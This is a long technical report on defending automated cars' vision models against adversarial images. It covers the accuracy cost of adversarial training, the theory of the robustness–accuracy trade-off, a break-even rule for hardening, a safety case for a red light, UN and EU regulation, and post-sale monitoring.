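Authentication is most useful when whoever runs the system owns the camera but not everything between the camera and the model. When a car stops at a traffic light it can't read, the remote operator who helps it sees video that has passed through a mobile network and several computers. Detectors would probably miss a small edit to the light, but a correctly working message authentication code (MAC) would reveal it and wouldn't raise a false alarm on an intact frame.

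Signing also helps archives, because someone might edit a recording years later with a generator that doesn't exist yet. No detector can be trained on that generator today, but a signature made at the time of recording will still expose the edit if the key has stayed secret and the signing method remains secure. The operator has to store the certificates with the video and avoid compressing it again, since recompression would break the signature.

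Detection may be the only option for pictures from strangers, because their cameras may not sign images and a monitoring service can't replace those cameras. The service can reduce its dependence on detectors by requiring its own inspectors to use signing cameras. It can then treat every other picture as an unverified report, as Network Rail does.

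## Deciding how much hardening is worth its cost

Signing images doesn't affect a model's accuracy, but adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on ordinary images. Nearly every image from a car's cameras is ordinary, so a small loss of accuracy on those images can outweigh a large gain under attack.

### How much accuracy adversarial training costs

Papers on hardened models usually report clean and robust accuracy, but rarely how accurate an ordinary model would have been. Bunzel (2026) worked this out in *VanillaBench* for 186 adversarially trained classifiers from the RobustBench ranking.

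The answer depends on which ordinary model serves as the reference, so Bunzel used several. Some came from Papers with Code, a website that lists published results, including the best and the median ordinary model for each collection of pictures. Another was the best ordinary model available in the year the hardened one came out. The fairest reference for judging the training itself is an ordinary model with the same architecture, because a hardened model can trail the best one simply by being smaller. The figures below are averages:

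| Pictures and attack budget | Hardened models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Points lost against same architecture | Points lost against median model | Points lost against best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 | 11.4 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, total change of 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 | 7.1 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 | 24.3 | 29.5 |
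| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 17.9 |

The ImageNet row is the most useful for a team working with real cameras, because the other collections contain tiny images. It is also the only row in which every hardened model has an exact match. For 94 models in the other rows, Bunzel had to use a related architecture. Excluding those models reduces the loss on CIFAR-100 from 17.5 points to 14.0.

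Losing 8.5 points of accuracy on ImageNet raises errors from about 18 to 27 per 100 pictures, an increase of nearly half. Individual results ranged from a loss of 20.5 points to a gain of 0.4. The true loss may be larger for some teams, because the ImageNet reference models use the original training recipes, and newer recipes produce better ordinary models.

The loss in clean accuracy has shrunk over time. Hardened ImageNet models from 2019 averaged 62.6% accuracy, 25 points behind the best ordinary model of that year. Those from 2024, the newest in the comparison, averaged 77.4% and were 14 points behind.

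All 186 models are classifiers, not road detectors. An ImageNet classifier chooses among 1,000 labels, many of them easy to confuse, while a car's detector has far fewer. Losses also varied widely among the detectors described earlier. PBCAT lowered Faster R-CNN's AP on people by only 0.8 points, while LipSSD lowered its detector's mAP by 3 points on driving scenes and 22 on everyday photographs. A team therefore has good reason to measure the loss on its own detector, since the 8.5-point figure is unlikely to predict it well.

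The team should also measure the loss separately for each kind of object, because an average loss of one point could fall mostly on stop signs.

### Whether the loss is unavoidable

Researchers disagree about whether a model must give up accuracy to become robust. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs an artificial problem in which it must. The model has to tell two classes apart using one strong clue and many weak ones. The strong clue is right 95% of the time, and a small change can't flip it. Each weak clue is barely better than a guess, but together they are almost always right.

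Suppose there are 10,000 weak clues. Each is a random number with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other. A single clue points to the right class 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every clue by 0.06 can move the average from +0.03 to −0.03, making it right only 0.1% of the time. The same shift is too small to change which class the strong clue points to, because that clue has a size of 1.

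A model that uses only the strong clue gets 95% of images right with or without an attack. A model can do better on clean images only by also using the weak clues. The strong clue is wrong in 5 of every 100 clean images. A model with 99% clean accuracy can make only one mistake per 100, so it must follow the weak clues in at least 4 of those 5.

Now the attacker reverses the weak clues in all 100 images. In 95 of them, the strong clue is right and the weak ones are wrong, which makes them look exactly like clean images of the other class with a wrong strong clue. The model follows the weak clues in at least four-fifths of these, so it gets at most 19 of the 100 right. The general limit is

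robust accuracy ≤ p ÷ (1 − p) × clean error

where p is how often the strong clue is right. With p at 95%, a model with 96% clean accuracy can reach at most 76% robust accuracy. More training data can't help, because the conflict is in the images themselves.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real pictures don't have this problem. They measured how far each picture is from the nearest one of a different class, counting the largest difference in any pixel value. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training pictures from different classes differed by 54 brightness steps, while the usual attack can change a pixel by only 8. In all four datasets they measured, the gap was at least three times the largest change allowed in an attack, after they set aside a few duplicates and very noisy pictures.

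They then proved that a model can be both accurate and robust if the classes are at least 2r apart. The model picks the class nearest to the image. A change smaller than r leaves the image less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so the answer stays the same. For the CIFAR-10 pictures, r would be 27 steps.

Building that model would require every possible picture of each class. The proof shows that a robust and accurate model exists, but not that anyone can train one. Yang and colleagues did find that existing training methods could be improved. When they added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it memorises less, clean accuracy on photographs of house numbers rose from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. An ordinary model still did better on clean images, at 96.7%.

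The reply is also weaker for patches than for faint noise. A red light and a green light may differ in only about 48 pixels of a frame, but by a large amount in each. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 8 brightness steps can't turn one into the other, but an attacker who can repaint the lamp can, and then no model can tell from that frame which color the light really is. The same is true of the digits on a speed limit sign.

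Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, argue that a robust model can exist but need too much data to learn. In their artificial problem, one faint clue reveals the answer, and a set of strong clues also determines it through a hidden rule with no pattern. An ordinary model can read the faint clue, but a robust model has to learn the rule one combination at a time. With 16 strong clues, each plus or minus, there are 65,536 combinations. A thousand training images cover at most 1.5% of them, and the model must guess the rest, so its robust accuracy averages less than 51%.

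Real pictures have patterns, so training on them shouldn't take nearly that much data. But Prach and Lampert also found that more data reliably made models more robust on three real datasets, including CIFAR-10. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) traces the conflict to shortcuts that happen to work in the training pictures, and argues that models should learn the real causes instead. That argument is more about changed surroundings than deliberate attacks.

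I think the explanation based on data fits the evidence best for faint noise, since accuracy and robustness have improved together as training sets grew. A team can check whether more images would help by training on a quarter, half and all of its images and seeing whether the hardened model is still improving. Very small collections behave differently. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when they had few images, especially of handwritten digits, whereas ARMOR's developers found the training unstable with 780 street images.

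### Losing less accuracy

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested how much larger models and more data could improve robustness on CIFAR-10. Their best model, trained on 300 million generated images, reached 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% robust accuracy, compared with 87.3% and 45.8% for the PGD training that Shafahi and colleagues measured in 2019.

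"Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies" (2024) predicted that accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images would level off near 90%. People also scored only about 90% on these images, because about one in ten no longer looked like its label. Matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors. Progress since then has been slow. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison, also from 2024, scores 93.6% on clean images and 75.3% on attacked ones.

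More recent results from ordinary models suggest that the choice of training images matters as well as the number. In the 2025 comparison of 36 models by Zimmerli and colleagues, the most robust was the largest version of DINOv2, trained on 142 million selected images. Two SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as many did almost as well. Model size mattered more than training data, but unlike extra data, a larger model takes longer to run on the vehicle.

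A team can also combine an ordinary model with a robust one. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, mix their answers like this:

mixed probability = (1 − α) × ordinary model's probability + α × robust model's probability

where α is at least one half. This works because a robust model tends to be much more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. MixedNUTS exaggerates that difference and counts the ordinary model's answer as 100% certain.

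Suppose the robust model's weight, α, is 0.6 and the sign says 30. On a clean image, the ordinary model gives 30 a probability of 100%, while the robust one gives 80 a probability of 50% and 30 a probability of 40%. The mixture gives 30 a probability of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 64%, so the ordinary model corrects the robust one's mistake. Under attack, the ordinary model gives 80 a probability of 100%, but the robust one gives 30 a probability of 90% and 80 a probability of 5%. The mixture still answers 30, with a probability of 54% against 43% for 80. If the robust model gave 30 a probability of only 60%, the mixture would answer 80.

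On CIFAR-100, mixing the two models raised clean accuracy by 7.9 points and lowered robust accuracy by 0.9 points, compared with the best robust model alone. On ImageNet, the mixture reached 81.5% clean and 58.5% robust accuracy. But both models have to run on every image.

*Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) gets a similar benefit from a single model. It trains two copies of a network, one on clean images and one on attacked images, and keeps a running average of their weights. After the first 75 rounds of training, it copies the average back into both networks every five rounds to keep them from drifting too far apart. The average is the finished model, and it runs as fast as either copy.

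| Pictures and network | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-32-10 | Ordinary adversarial training | 87.3% | 46.1% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-32-10 | Generalist++ | 91.0% | 52.9% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Ordinary adversarial training | 64.0% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Generalist++ | 65.5% | 35.9% |

The improvement is large on CIFAR-10's tiny pictures but small on ImageNet, where the gain in robust accuracy is 46 of the 5,000 test pictures. The CIFAR-10 gains may therefore not carry over to a team's own cameras. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 pictures with natural faults such as blur also rose, from 74.8% to 79.3%, which would be useful in a car even without an attacker. Researchers are still looking for better training methods, as in *Robust Alignment* (2026).

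### Costs besides accuracy

Some costs come once per version of the model and others on every frame:

| Cost | When the team pays it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | For each new version | PBCAT took 44 hours on eight graphics cards |
| Delay | On every frame | AdROD's always-on mode runs at 5.4 frames a second; randomized smoothing usually needs thousands of predictions per image |
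| False alarms | Throughout ordinary driving | One wrong flag in 1,000 frames means 108 an hour |
| Validation | After every change | Repeating the clean, attacked and road tests |
| Updates | Whenever attacks or generators change | A new detector of generated images every four weeks |

Training is often the cheapest part of hardening a model, even though it gets the most attention in research papers. *Implementing Responsible AI* (2023) warns that retraining a system without testing it thoroughly can make it unstable or change its behaviour in unintended ways. A model retrained to resist a new adversarial sticker may have become worse at detecting pedestrians in rain, so the team has to test both abilities.

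This is a good reason to keep the parts that change often separate from the model that finds signs and lights. If the team retrained that model every four weeks, it would barely finish validating one version before starting the next. Updating a separate detector of generated images needs a shorter round of tests, provided its alarms can't directly trigger the brakes.

Adversarially trained models also need updates, because their robustness may not carry over to stickers in new colours. An attacker can recolour a sticker much faster than a carmaker can validate a new model.

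### A break-even rule

A team can compare the harm from extra mistakes on clean images with the harm it avoids on attacked ones. Let

- a be the share of images that someone has attacked
- c be the added error rate on clean images
- g be the reduction in the error rate on attacked images
- w be how harmful an error on an attacked image is, compared with an error on a clean one.

If an error on a clean image counts as 1, hardening adds (1 − a) × c of harm per image and avoids a × w × g. It pays when the harm avoided is greater:

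a × w × g > (1 − a) × c

Dividing both sides by (1 − a) × w × g gives

a ÷ (1 − a) > c ÷ (w × g)

Suppose hardening lowers accuracy on clean images by 1 point and raises accuracy under attack by 50 points. If all errors are equally harmful, hardening reduces overall harm once more than about 2% of images are attacked (1 ÷ 50 = 0.02). If an error under attack is 100 times as harmful as one on a clean image, the threshold falls to 0.02%, or one image in 5,000.

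The thresholds change a lot with the figures that go in:

| Case | Points lost on clean images | Points gained under attack | Threshold at w = 1 | Threshold at w = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented figures | 1 | 50 | 2.0% | 0.02% |
| PBCAT on people, against AdvPatch | 0.8 | 40.3 | 1.9% | 0.02% |
| Average hardened ImageNet classifier | 8.5 | 46.7 | 15% | 0.18% |

The PBCAT row is only approximate because AP isn't an error rate. The ImageNet row assumes that an ordinary classifier gets nothing right under attack, which makes hardening look slightly better than it is.

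Even 0.02% is a high rate of attack. At that rate, a car that passes 20 stop signs a day would meet an attacked one about every 250 days. Yang and colleagues accept that a car will rarely encounter an adversarial sign, and that a designer might therefore prefer the ordinary model, which is more accurate.

However, w can be much larger than 100, because it includes the chance that an error affects the car's behaviour. A tracker usually compensates for a single missed frame. If one clean error in 1,000 leads to a wrong decision, compared with one in two errors caused by an attack designed to last across many frames, w is 500 even if the resulting accidents are equally serious. For the same reason, a team should count whole approaches to a sign rather than single frames where it can.

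### Unknown attack rates and attackers who react

The rule depends on the attack rate, which nobody knows. With w at 500 and the invented figures above, the threshold is one attacked sign in 25,000. A team might reasonably guess anything from one in 10,000 to one in 10 million, and under the rule hardening is worth its cost at the first rate but not at the second.

Measuring the attack rate is possible but slow. To be 95% confident that it is below one in 25,000, the team would have to check about 75,000 randomly chosen signs and find no attacks. It couldn't choose them from the car's own detections, because those would leave out any sign that an attack had hidden.

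Past rates also do little to predict future ones. Someone could publish an effective sticker pattern tomorrow, and it might work on every car that uses the same vision model.

Attackers may also respond to the hardening itself. Suppose attackers target 0.015% of signs, w is 100, and hardening cuts the error rate under attack from 90% to 40% while adding one clean error per 100 signs. The harm avoided depends on what the attackers do next:

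| Attackers' response | Attack rate after hardening | Error rate under attack after hardening | Harm avoided per 100 signs | Harm added per 100 signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.015% | 40% | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Half of them give up | 0.0075% | 40% | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| They redesign the attack | 0.015% | 80% | 0.15 | 1.00 |

Hardening is worthwhile only if it deters some attackers. If they redesign the attack instead, most of the benefit disappears. Clothing made to beat a hardened detector showed that this is a realistic worry, so the team should take its value of g from adaptive attacks.

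I would use the rule to reject methods with poor trade-offs, such as one that loses 8 points of accuracy on clean stop signs and gains little against an adaptive attack. I wouldn't use it to decide against hardening just because attacks seem rare today. A team near the threshold can train and validate a hardened model now, keep it in reserve, and install it if attacks start to appear. This costs money but doesn't reduce accuracy in the meantime.

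### Three packages for one car

The designers of the car in the threat table could choose among three packages.

The first package adds only checks and leaves the main model unchanged. It compares signs and lights with a map, requires 1.5 seconds of steady green before accepting a green light, discards exposures that don't match, and starts AdROD when a sign vanishes. It also keeps enhanced images away from the parts that read signs and lamps. The second package adds adversarial training on images that include false signs on walls. The "everything" package also includes an always-on AdROD, a certified sign classifier, an authenticated camera link and a detector of generated images.

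The entries below are judgements based on the tests described so far, since nobody has tested these combinations together:

| | Checks only | Checks and adversarial training | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| False stop sign | Caught where the map is current | Possibly fewer false detections, but untested | No clear further gain |
| Stickers on the stop sign | Often caught, if the detector saw the sign first | Better, because the detector itself misses fewer signs | Better still, with a guarantee for some small stickers once the sign is found |
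| Pulsed light | Mostly caught in a prototype | The same | The same |
| Enhancer changes a sign or lamp | Avoided | The same | The same |
| Red light edited to green on the cable | A steady edit gets through | The same | Rejected |
| Accuracy on clean images | Main model unchanged, with some needless slowing | Perhaps 1 point lost, but possibly much more | A further loss in the sign classifier, from 99.2% to 93.7% in one test |
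| Delay | Small until a check starts AdROD | The same | Large on every frame |
| Upkeep | Maps and alarm thresholds | Retraining and full validation as attacks change | All of that, plus keys, certificates and frequent detector updates |

For this car, I would install the checks first and add adversarial training if the measured loss on clean stop signs is about a point or less. The checks deal with several of the threats with few drawbacks, but AdROD's triggered mode can't recover a sign that the ordinary detector never found. Adversarial training is the main way to help the detector find such signs.

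The "Everything" package is hard to justify here because much of its extra protection is against the edited video stream, which ranked last, and its always-on detectors would slow the processing of every frame. The authenticated link is worth adding on its own when the carmaker next changes its cameras, because it doesn't reduce accuracy on clean images.

Several things would change this choice. If adversarial training lowered performance on clean stop signs by 5 points, I would keep the hardened model in reserve. If someone published stickers that worked on this car's detector, I would accept a larger drop. A car without a driver has nobody to correct a missed sign, which raises w and favours the second package. For a monitoring service that accepts uploaded photographs, edited images are the biggest threat and a delay of several seconds is acceptable. Such a service should start with cameras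 that sign their images and independent sensors, and use detectors of generated images as a further check.

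## Justifying the system to a regulator and keeping it safe in use

Once a team has chosen its defences, it has to justify the car to a regulator, usually with a safety case. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines this as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. Its main claim states what the car will or won't do. The argument breaks that claim into smaller ones that together make it true, and test results, proofs or records from the road support each of them.

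### A safety case for one red light

One example is the claim that "a printed pattern does not make the car run a red light". Suppose the car reads lights with a system like ATLAS, which researchers attacked in Karlsruhe, and follows two rules suggested earlier. It treats lasting disagreement between lights as "unknown", and it accepts green only after 1.5 seconds of almost unbroken green readings.

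A printed pattern could fool this car in three ways. The car might mistake something on the poster for its own green light, fail to detect the red lamp, or detect the lamp but classify it as green. The safety case needs a smaller claim for each of these failures, and another to cover future software.

| Smaller claim | Why it should hold | Evidence so far | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car ignores a false light on a poster | The map shows where the real lights are | ATLAS filtered out false lights in Karlsruhe | A poster on the same pole may be close enough to match the map |
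| The car stops if a pattern hides the light | "Unknown" counts as red | ATLAS marked hidden lights as "unknown" | A remembered green must expire quickly |
| A pattern can't make the car accept red as green | Other lights contradict it, or the false green doesn't last | Attacking one of several lights had no effect | Weakest step: at a junction with one light, some patches produced a lasting false green |
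| All this stays true after an update | The team repeats the tests | None until the team has done it | Depends on the team's discipline |

At a junction with a single light, a patch that makes the detector report a false green for more than 1.5 seconds passes every check in the table. This attack would probably be harder without access to the detector's weights, but the claim is that the car never runs the light.

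More test drives can't fully fix this step. If the car drives past printed patches 300 times without a failure, the team can be 95% confident that the failure rate for patches of that kind is below 1%. After only 30 drives without a failure, the rate could be as high as 9.5% at the same confidence level. Neither figure applies to a patch that someone later designs to fool this car.

The team could add independent evidence at these junctions, such as a radio message from the signal or a remote operator's decision. It could also narrow the claim to junctions where at least two lights control the car's lane and the patch affects only one. The car would then have to avoid single-light junctions, and the case would rest on the assumption that nobody puts a patch under every light. If the team writes that assumption down, the people who monitor the car will know to look for junctions where it fails.

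### UN rules on cybersecurity and updates

The main binding text on vehicle cybersecurity is *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). It binds the countries that apply it. A carmaker needs a certificate for how it manages cyber risks, valid for up to three years, and a separate approval for each type of vehicle. The authority must refuse approval if the carmaker's risk assessment is incomplete or its testing insufficient.

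The regulation's list of threats doesn't mention cameras, road signs or adversarial examples. The closest entries are interference with sensors and manipulation of the information a sensor collects, such as using a magnet on a gearbox sensor. The remedies listed for these entries are controls on remote access and measures against unauthorised access, neither of which would stop someone taping a poster to a pole. Comparing data from different sources, a remedy suggested for falsified driving data, is more useful here. A car does this when it checks a traffic light against a map.

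A carmaker can't ignore printed patterns just because they aren't on the list. It has to assess "any other relevant risk" and find another remedy where the listed one isn't sufficient. It might argue that a sticker isn't a cyber threat, since the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to electrical or electronic components. The magnet example weakens that argument, because a magnet also corrupts a reading without changing any software. The comparison is inexact, though, because the magnet has to be on the vehicle and a sticker can be across the street.

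The regulation covers an edited video stream, which ranked last for the car in the threat table, much more clearly than the false stop sign or the stickers. It lists replayed messages and devices that intercept data inside the vehicle, and it requires the vehicle to verify that messages are authentic and intact.

UN Regulation 156 covers software updates and how carmakers manage them, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a page from the Vehicle Certification Agency, Britain's approval authority. A retrained vision model normally reaches cars as a software update, so the regulation matters when a team hardens a model already on the road.

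### The coming rules for automated driving

UNECE's vehicle forum adopted a regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026), but it isn't in force yet. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of the draft, numbered 185, on 30 July. The draft counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of those countries object within six months, by the end of January 2027.

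A companion text, the Global Technical Regulation, would require a safety case, monitoring after sale, and tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads, according to *ADS* (2026), a page on the vehicle-rules tracking site GlobalAutoRegs. Minutes collected by the site describe both drafts as relying more on safety cases, safety management and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. A regulator would then spend much of its time on arguments like the one about the red light, and would need staff who can find the weakest step in each.

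### How the EU's AI Act applies to cars

Unlike Regulation 155, Article 15 of the EU's AI Act mentions adversarial examples. It requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (European Commission, *Article 15*). Where appropriate, developers must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to cause a mistake. The article lists backup systems and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, so a second sensor or a safe default can count towards it, as can a hardened model.

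Article 15 does not apply directly to cars. Vehicle-approval law is in Section B of the Act's Annex I, and the Future of Life Institute's copy of the amended *Article 2* shows that only a few other articles apply to products in that section. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the annex lists the EU's railway directive in the same section, so the same rules apply to AI in trains.

Article 15 can still affect cars through later vehicle rules. According to the European Commission's *Article 109*, when the EU adopts certain detailed rules on AI safety components under its vehicle-safety regulation, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. That wording lets the EU adapt or soften the requirements, so carmakers won't know exactly what they must do until the rules are adopted.

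The Act's rules for high-risk systems now start later than first planned. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. Article 15 will still not apply to cars in August 2028, because of the exception for Section B. A gauge reader that serves as a safety component in a gas or electricity supply would probably fall under Annex III, so its developer should plan for December 2027.

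The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which changed the dates, cites late technical standards as one reason for the delay. It also gives some developers a shorter route to compliance. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a high-risk system that meets the relevant conditions of the EU's general product-security law counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. Complying this way wouldn't, on its own, show that a model can read a gauge with a sticker beside it.

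### What is binding, and whether there is a pass mark

| Text | Status | Use |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Binding where a country applies it | Risk assessment, testing, monitoring and yearly reports |
| UN Regulation 156 | Binding where a country applies it | Management of software updates |
| Draft UN Regulation 185 | Not yet in force | Safety case and monitoring for automated driving |
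| AI Act, Article 15 | Binding on other high-risk systems from the postponed dates, and on cars only through later vehicle rules | Measures against adversarial examples |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary standard | Hazards from a system that works as designed but copes badly with a situation |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification | Safety of AI in road vehicles |
| NIST's taxonomy | Advisory | Shared vocabulary for attacks and defences |

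The voluntary texts can still influence an approval. UNECE names an earlier version of ISO 21448 as an example of what an authority's staff should know. That standard covers an ordinary advert that happens to look like a stop sign, whereas a poster designed to fool the detector is a security problem. The car may brake in the same way for both, so the safety and security teams should share their test images.

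*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is a taxonomy that was written for NIST, the US standards institute, to inform future standards and practice guides. It helps a carmaker and a regulator use terms such as "evasion" (attacks with adversarial examples) to mean the same thing.

Neither Regulation 155 nor Article 15 sets a numerical threshold for robustness. Approval authorities must tell one another what minimum performance levels they use for Regulation 155, so a carmaker should ask its authority whether it has set any for camera attacks.

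A single legal pass mark, such as 60% robust accuracy against AutoAttack, might do nothing to prevent attacks that use stickers. But without any number, an authority has little basis for rejecting a weak case that is well written. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, by Nolte and colleagues, identifies shortcomings in Article 15 and offers analysis to help with standards and benchmarks. A sensible compromise would be to fix the test procedure, including an adaptive attack by an outside team, and let the required score depend on the harm a mistake could cause.

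### Recording disagreements and reviewing odd signs

Regulation 155 requires carmakers to monitor vehicles continually after sale, including by analysing vehicle data and logs for signs of attack. At least once a year, they must report the results and confirm that their protections still work.

The most useful events to log are disagreements, such as when the map has a stop sign that the camera doesn't detect, two lights for one lane show different colours, or the camera detects a green light while radar tracks a lorry crossing the junction. For each event, the car should save the time, place, software version, sensor readings and a few raw frames. Ten frames at the 3.5 megabytes calculated earlier take up 35 megabytes, while saving every frame would take 105 megabytes a second. Saving only a few frames also makes it easier to respect drivers' privacy, which the regulation requires.

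Records from many cars make it easier to tell a real attack from ordinary errors. Suppose 200 cars pass a sign each day and 1% of them log a disagreement, for an average of two reports a day. If the errors are independent, ten or more reports will occur by chance on about one day in 25,000. An operator watching 10,000 signs would therefore see a chance cluster every two or three days, rarely enough for a person to review each one. Fog or a low sun can cause errors at many signs at once, so the operator should compare each sign with others nearby on the same day.

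The reviewer looks at the clips first and sends someone to the site if the clips don't explain the reports. If there is a suspicious pattern, the operator should ask the road authority to remove it and add photographs of it to the test set. The operator should also review a random sample of signs that caused no disagreement, because an attack that fools every source leaves nothing unusual in the log.

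### Reporting a weakness

An outside researcher who finds a working attack should first tell the manufacturer privately, with enough detail to reproduce it. The manufacturer should have a public contact address for these reports and pass them to the vision model's supplier, because other carmakers may use the same model. Publishing the attack's success rates and the defences that failed is useful to everyone, but publishing a printable copy of the pattern mainly helps attackers.

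A weakness in a vision model can take longer to fix than an ordinary software bug because the model may have to be retrained and fully validated again. Regulation 155 requires a response within a "reasonable timeframe" but doesn't specify a number of days. Until the fix is ready, the manufacturer can lower the car's speed near affected signs, require a second source to confirm a reading before the car accepts it, or switch off the function.

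### Retesting after each update

A carmaker must notify the authority of any change that affects a vehicle's cybersecurity performance or the required documents. The authority can accept the change under the existing approval or require further assessment and tests.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands proposed regulating AI in vehicles through the manufacturer's processes in October 2026, so that model updates would not need re-approval. Security fixes would reach cars sooner, but the manufacturer's own tests would be the main protection against a retrained model that has got worse at something else. An authority that accepts such a system should at least inspect the test records and repeat a sample of the attacks itself.

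The safety case shows which tests an update makes out of date:

| What changed | What the team should repeat |
|---|---|
| The detector's or classifier's weights | The clean baseline, newly prepared attacks and printed tests, especially at single-light junctions |
| The camera or its image processing | The clean baseline, printed tests and pulsed-light tests |
| The map or the way the car matches lights to it | Tests with false lights and neighbouring lanes |
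| Alarm thresholds or voting times | False alarms per hour and the delay in recognising a real red light |

### When a defence is decaying

A defence can get weaker even if nobody changes it, because attackers learn and streets change. Several signs should prompt a review:

- The team's own attackers need less time or fewer attempts to beat it than they did a year ago.
- Someone publishes an attack that works on a similar model.
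- Disagreements rise at particular places, while nearby signs stay normal.
- Remote operators or drivers correct the car more often.
- The share of lights marked "unknown" rises, perhaps because a city has installed new lamps.
- A check stops raising alarms.

A drop in alarms can mean that there are fewer attacks or that an update has disabled the check. Running a stored attack through the system every month will show whether the check still works.

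The team should decide before release what would make it withdraw a model. Reasonable triggers include a confirmed case of a car running a red light because of a manipulated image, or a printed attack that works repeatedly on a test track. Going back to the previous version helps only if the latest update caused the weakness. A new attack, such as a printed sticker, may fool both versions, so the team should test the old one against it before switching back. If both fail, the manufacturer has to switch off the function or limit where the car can use it, and a car with no driver may have to stop running. If the manufacturer doesn't respond adequately, the authority can withdraw the manufacturer's cybersecurity certificate.

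These duties continue until the last vehicle of that type is off the road, which may be long after production ends. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Germany asked UNECE's working group in May 2026 what should happen if a manufacturer goes out of business and can no longer meet its post-sale safety duties. One option would be to require automated functions to switch off after a set period without support, since nobody would be checking the model against new attacks.
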